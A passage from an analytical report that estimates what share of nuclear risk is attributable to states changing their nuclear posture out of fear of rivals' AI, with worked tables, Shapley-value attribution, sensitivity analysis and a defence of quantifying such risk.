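where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost. If D is 100 and I is zero, the prize has to be worth 9,900 when π is 1% but only 100 when π is 50%. AI that could find hidden missiles might therefore make a strike tempting for a far smaller gain. Turning that into a yearly risk would require knowing how often leaders face such a choice and what they think they would gain.

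Other work describes how AI could raise nuclear risk without estimating by how much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify three routes: autonomous weapons that attack command systems, intelligence that reveals where nuclear weapons are, and military decisions that rely on AI. The second route involves posture, because states that feel exposed may move toward hair-trigger alert even if they are wrong about the exposure. They use numbers to compare racing with cooperating, but only the order of the numbers matters. Rendall and colleagues discuss the same fear alongside automation and preventive war, and give no probability for any of them. AI Frontiers argues that AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Of these, only arms racing clearly involves posture.

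A research sketch by Rethink Priorities (2023) came closer to the right method by separating four ways that narrow AI systems might raise nuclear risk and listing the questions to answer in judging the size of each. It suggests that people may have overrated some of the effects, but does not estimate them.

### The third-state example

In the example of a third country adopting launch on warning, the new posture raised the rate of mistaken launches by half, so it accounts for a third of the new rate. If fear of AI explains a fraction f of the adoption, then fear of AI accounts for f/3 of the new rate.

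| Part of the adoption due to fear of AI | Share of mistaken launches | Share of all nuclear use, experts' figures | Share of all nuclear use, superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 7% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 17% | 8.0% | 3.8% |

The last two columns are lower because mistaken launches account for only part of the probability of nuclear use. The experts and superforecasters in the 2024 survey disagreed about how large that part is.

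The evidence on China's motives supports attributing between 0% and 20% of the risk to fear of AI. The 50% row would fit a state that changed its plans soon after seeing a rival use AI to find its launchers, but no state is known to have done so.

### Adding the other changes

The full calculation applies the formula from the beginning, r₀ × p × f × (k − 1), to each posture change and adds the results. Here r₀ is the rate without the change, p is the chance of the change, f is the part due to fear of AI, and k is the relative risk once the change is in place. Each cell in the upper part of the table shows p × f × (k − 1), the increase as a percentage of r₀.

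| Posture change | Low | Middle | High | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China adopts launch on warning | 0.9 × 0.10 × −0.03 = −0.27% | 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.14 = 1.26% | 0.9 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 4.50% | p and f: assumptions; k: expert judgement, adjusted by assumption |
| China builds more warheads | 1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.10% | 1 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.40% | 1 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.50% | p: data; f and k: assumptions |
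| Russia fields new weapons | 1 × 0.02 × 0 = 0% | 1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.10% | 1 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.50% | p: data; f and k: assumptions |
| United States deploys more warheads | 0.7 × 0.02 × 0 = 0% | 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.07% | 0.7 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.70% | All assumptions |
| Pakistan puts several warheads on each missile | 0.5 × 0.10 × −0.10 = −0.50% | 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.10% | 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 1.50% | All assumptions |
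| Some state delegates or automates launch authority | 0.05 × 0.50 × −0.10 = −0.25% | 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.10% | 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 2.00% | All assumptions |
| **Total, relative to r₀** | **−0.9%** | **2.0%** | **10.7%** | |
| Rate without the changes, r₀ | 0.1% a year | 0.5% a year | 1.2% a year | Low: expert judgement; middle: assumption; high: data with a uniform prior |
| **Added risk a year** | **−0.001 points** | **0.010 points** | **0.13 points** | |
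| **Share of all nuclear risk** | **−1%** | **1.6%** | **6%** | |

The share is slightly smaller than the total relative to r₀ because the posture changes also add risk for reasons unrelated to AI, which increases the overall risk that the share is measured against. In the middle case, the six changes together raise the risk by about 30%, and fear of AI accounts for 2 of those 30 points.

The values of k for China's launch on warning come from the third-state example and the estimates for deliberate use. The high value is the experts' 19% for extra false-alarm launches plus 6% because the new posture alarms the United States. The middle value is the average of the experts' and superforecasters' figures for false alarms, on the assumption that deterrence and alarm cancel out. The low value is half the superforecasters' 8%, since most Chinese warheads may stay in storage, minus 7.5% for attacks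 that the posture deters.

The low total is negative because some posture changes may make nuclear war less likely, in which case removing the fear of AI would slightly raise the risk. The low case therefore keeps f above zero, because if fear of AI had no influence on posture, the total would be zero.

The low case also uses the lowest r₀, which makes the benefit look very small. With r₀ at 1.2%, the same posture changes would reduce the risk by 0.011 percentage points a year.

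The figures are averages over about a decade. In the middle case, fear of AI leads China to adopt launch on warning about a year earlier than it otherwise would. This earlier adoption adds about 0.06 points to the probability of nuclear use in that extra year and nothing in the other nine.

### When causes overlap

The calculation estimates how the annual probability of nuclear use would change if fear of AI disappeared and other causes stayed. People often want to know instead how the risk divides among its causes, and the two answers can be very different.

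Suppose, with invented figures, that fear of AI multiplies nuclear risk by 1.5 and all other causes together multiply it by 2. A starting rate of 1 would then rise to 3.

| What disappears | Rate that remains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | 2 | 33% |
| The other causes | 1.5 | 50% |
| Both | 1 | 67% |

The reductions from removing fear of AI alone and the other causes alone add up to 83%, which is more than the reduction from removing both. The two reductions overlap because fear of AI and the other causes make each other worse. Fear of AI adds 1 to the rate when the other causes are present, but only 0.5 without them.

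One way to divide the 67% is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each cause's effect over the possible orders of removal. Removing fear of AI first lowers the rate by 1, and removing it second lowers it by 0.5. The average is 0.75, or 25% of the original 3. Removing the other causes lowers the rate by 1.5 if they go first and by 1 if they go second, for an average of 1.25, or 42%. The two shares now add up to 67%.

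A government deciding whether to reassure a rival about AI should use the 33% figure, because reassurance would leave the other causes in place. The 25% figure is a fair share of the responsibility, but no single action would reduce the risk by that amount.

The two methods differ most when either cause alone would have been enough. Suppose either American missile defences or fear of AI alone would have led China to adopt launch on warning. Removing the fear of AI would change nothing, so f would be 0. Averaging over the order in which the causes are removed would still give AI half the responsibility, because removing the fear after the missile defences would prevent the change. If China needed both reasons, f would be 1, while the average would again be one half. The estimates of f here depend on whether China would have acted without the fear, which is why they are low despite evidence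 that Chinese experts take American AI seriously.

The 2024 survey offers some evidence of overlap, though between policies rather than fears. Williams and colleagues asked about six general policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and reviews of how nuclear systems might fail. The experts' separate reductions add up to 94%, and multiplying the six relative risks gives 0.35 of the present risk. But the experts expected all six policies together to reduce the risk only to 0.5 of its present level, which suggests they thought several policies would prevent the same wars. For superforecasters, the product is 0.64 and the estimate for all six together is 0.58, so they may have expected the policies to reinforce one another slightly. These comparisons use medians, and the superforecasters' gap is too small to be strong evidence of this.

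Some causes are also hard to separate because they share a source. Horowitz (2026) argues that states more confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to integrate AI in ways that make rapid escalation possible. If he is right, a government that loses that confidence because it fears AI might both raise its alert level and rush AI into its command system. An estimate of the risk from fear would be too low if it treated the rushed integration as an unrelated technical risk, and too high if it counted the whole effect of the lost confidence as both a posture effect and a technical risk.

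Kempkey and colleagues face the same problem in their work on how smaller wars could draw in the great powers. They multiply the rate of such wars by the chances that great powers join in, that the war escalates and that nobody manages to calm it. A driver such as shorter decision times could appear at several points in their models. They flag these shared drivers but do not calculate the net effect, because the total would be too low if pathways reinforce each other and too high if a driver is counted repeatedly.

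The Stockholm peace research institute, SIPRI (2025), asks whether military AI creates new nuclear risks, worsens existing ones or changes how escalation works. The calculation here can represent the worsening of existing risks through k, but it would miss a new kind of risk unlike any existing route to nuclear use.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time to its low or high value. The middle case adds 0.010 percentage points to the annual probability of nuclear use, or about 10 extra uses per 100,000 years.

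| Input changed | Low and high values | Extra uses per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without the changes, r₀ | 0.1% and 1.2% | 2 to 24 |
| f for China's launch on warning | 0 and 0.20 | 4 to 16 |
| k for China's launch on warning | 0.97 and 1.25 | 3 to 15 |
| k for delegated or automated launch | 0.9 and 1.4 | 8 to 15 |
| k for Pakistan's missiles | 0.9 and 1.15 | 7 to 13 |
| f for China's warheads | 0 and 0.10 | 8 to 12 |
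| k for China's warheads | 1.02 and 1.15 | 9 to 12 |

The baseline rate has the largest effect on the added risk, but it doesn't change the share attributed to fear of AI, because it multiplies every source of risk equally. That share depends most, and about equally, on how far fear of AI influenced China's warning posture and how dangerous that posture is. Even a perfect account of Chinese motives would leave much of the uncertainty, since outsiders would still disagree about the danger of false alarms.

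The choice of model affects the result more than any row in the table. At the 2013 false-alarm model's median, a third country's launch on warning adds 0.45 percentage points to the annual risk, far more than the forecasters' figures imply. With p at 0.9 and f at 0.10, fear of AI would then add about 40 uses per 100,000 years through China's warning posture alone, four times the whole middle estimate. But that model's median for American and Russian mistaken launches is 0.9% a year, so a reader who adopts it should also raise r₀, and the share of risk attributed to fear of AI would then rise much less than the added risk.

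Reactions by other states could also matter. If every rise in China's readiness led other states to raise theirs, and this doubled the total effect, the first row of the calculation would double and the middle estimate would increase from 10 to about 16. These reactions count only if they would not have happened otherwise.

The high case is about 13 times the middle case because it sets every uncertain input to an unfavourable value. That combination would be very unlikely if the inputs were independent. They are probably somewhat linked, since leaders who greatly fear AI may also be more willing to believe a false alarm. Even so, the high case is better treated as a stress test than as the upper end of a confidence interval.

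### Whether fear of AI could be most of the risk

To account for most nuclear risk through posture changes alone, fear of AI would need a relative risk above 2. Its relative risk is about 1.02 in the middle case and 1.07 in the high case.

The posture changes in the table are too small for fear of AI to account for that much of the risk. Even if fear of AI were the sole reason for all of them, it would account for 23% of the risk with the middle values of k and p and 40% with the high ones.

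More dangerous changes would not be sufficient either if other motives explained most of them. If every harmful change has the same f, the share is

f × S / (1 + S)

where S is the combined increase in risk from all the changes. S / (1 + S) is always less than 1, so the share can never exceed f. With f at 20%, fear of AI could not account for more than a fifth of the risk however dangerous the new postures were. With f at 75%, the postures would have to triple the risk before the fear accounted for half of it.

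In the 2024 survey, the experts' median relative risk of a nuclear catastrophe was 2.3 if China invaded Taiwan, 3.1 if fighting between Russia and the United States killed more than 500 people in a year, and 4 if someone deliberately used a nuclear weapon. The events that resembled fear-driven posture changes had medians between 1.0 and 1.1. To double nuclear risk, fear of AI would therefore have to change postures so drastically that the result was as dangerous as a war between nuclear powers.

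The broader guess about AI-linked risks could still be right, because it includes other routes to nuclear use, such as errors by AI in nuclear command. The survey's experts expected the policy on such AI to reduce the risk by 20%, and its superforecasters expected a 7% reduction. Both figures are larger than the middle estimate for posture changes.

New nuclear states might add a similar amount. In Allison and Herzog's model, the chance of at least one undetected attempt in a decade rises from 16% with limited AI to 76% with the fastest progress and opportunistic attempts. The survey's experts said that a new nuclear state other than Iran would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 1.3. If every undetected attempt produced a bomb, the extra 60 points would raise the risk by about

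0.60 × 0.3 = 18%

by the end of the decade. Many attempts would fail, so this is closer to an upper limit for the route. It also treats a forecast revision as though it measured cause and effect.

Combining the experts' 20% reduction, this 18% increase and the middle estimate for posture gives

(1 / 0.8) × 1.18 × 1.02 ≈ 1.5

or an attributable share of about a third. The sum mixes nuclear use with nuclear catastrophe and assumes very fast AI progress, so it can only indicate a rough size. It leaves out a war over a rival's AI programme and the general upheaval that rapid progress might bring. Those would have to supply most of the remaining difference if AI is to account for more than half of nuclear risk, and nobody has estimated them.

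The comparison also depends on the period, since the table covers roughly the next ten years and the informal guess covers 30. If AI eventually made submarines easy to track, f and k could both be much higher than they are now.

### The objection that the numbers are too precise

The estimate of added risk is a guess, because it comes from multiplying a dozen other guesses. Nearly every f in the calculation is an assumption, and no future observation will show what China would have done without American AI. The table gives two decimal places so that readers can check the addition, not because the estimates are that precise.

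Researchers differ on how far to quantify nuclear risk. Kempkey and colleagues refuse to put parameters on one of their pathways because doing so would give false precision. Elsewhere, when they call an increase "highly likely", they are expressing confidence about its direction and making no claim about its size. The Carnegie Endowment considers it possible in theory to forecast the overall risk of nuclear conflict, although its own participants disagreed enormously. An article on the 2024 survey, summarised by the Belfer Center, presents forecasts as a complement to formal models, wargames and other methods that each have limits.

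Williams and colleagues think words can mislead more than numbers, though they acknowledge that people may trust a number more than they should. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% and told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers thought "a real possibility" could mean anything from 20% to 80%. If this report concluded only that fear of AI makes "a real contribution" to nuclear risk, one reader might take that to mean 2% and another 50%.

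They also cite research in which replacing exact percentages with broad ranges made forecasts less accurate. The researchers could score those forecasts by checking whether the events happened. The finding is less relevant here because nobody can score an estimate of the share of risk attributable to fear of AI.

The better defence of the numbers is that other people can find mistakes in them. Allison and Herzog report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in their fastest scenarios. Under their formula, the reduction appears to be only about 6%, because the share of attempts that escape notice when detection is at its minimum falls from 90% to 85%. Readers can see this discrepancy because Allison and Herzog published the formula. Readers who disagree with the calculation here can likewise replace the 10% for China's motives with another figure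 and see how much the answer changes.

The limit on the share holds for any value of r₀ and any level of danger, because fear of AI cannot account for a larger share of the risk than of the posture changes through which it acts. To attribute most of the risk through posture to fear of AI, a critic would have to show that this fear was the main reason for those changes and that they had at least doubled the chance of nuclear use. The sign of the middle estimate is less secure. If China's new posture deters more attacks than it causes false-alarm launches, the largest row in the table becomes negative, and modest changes to the other rows could eliminate the small positive total.
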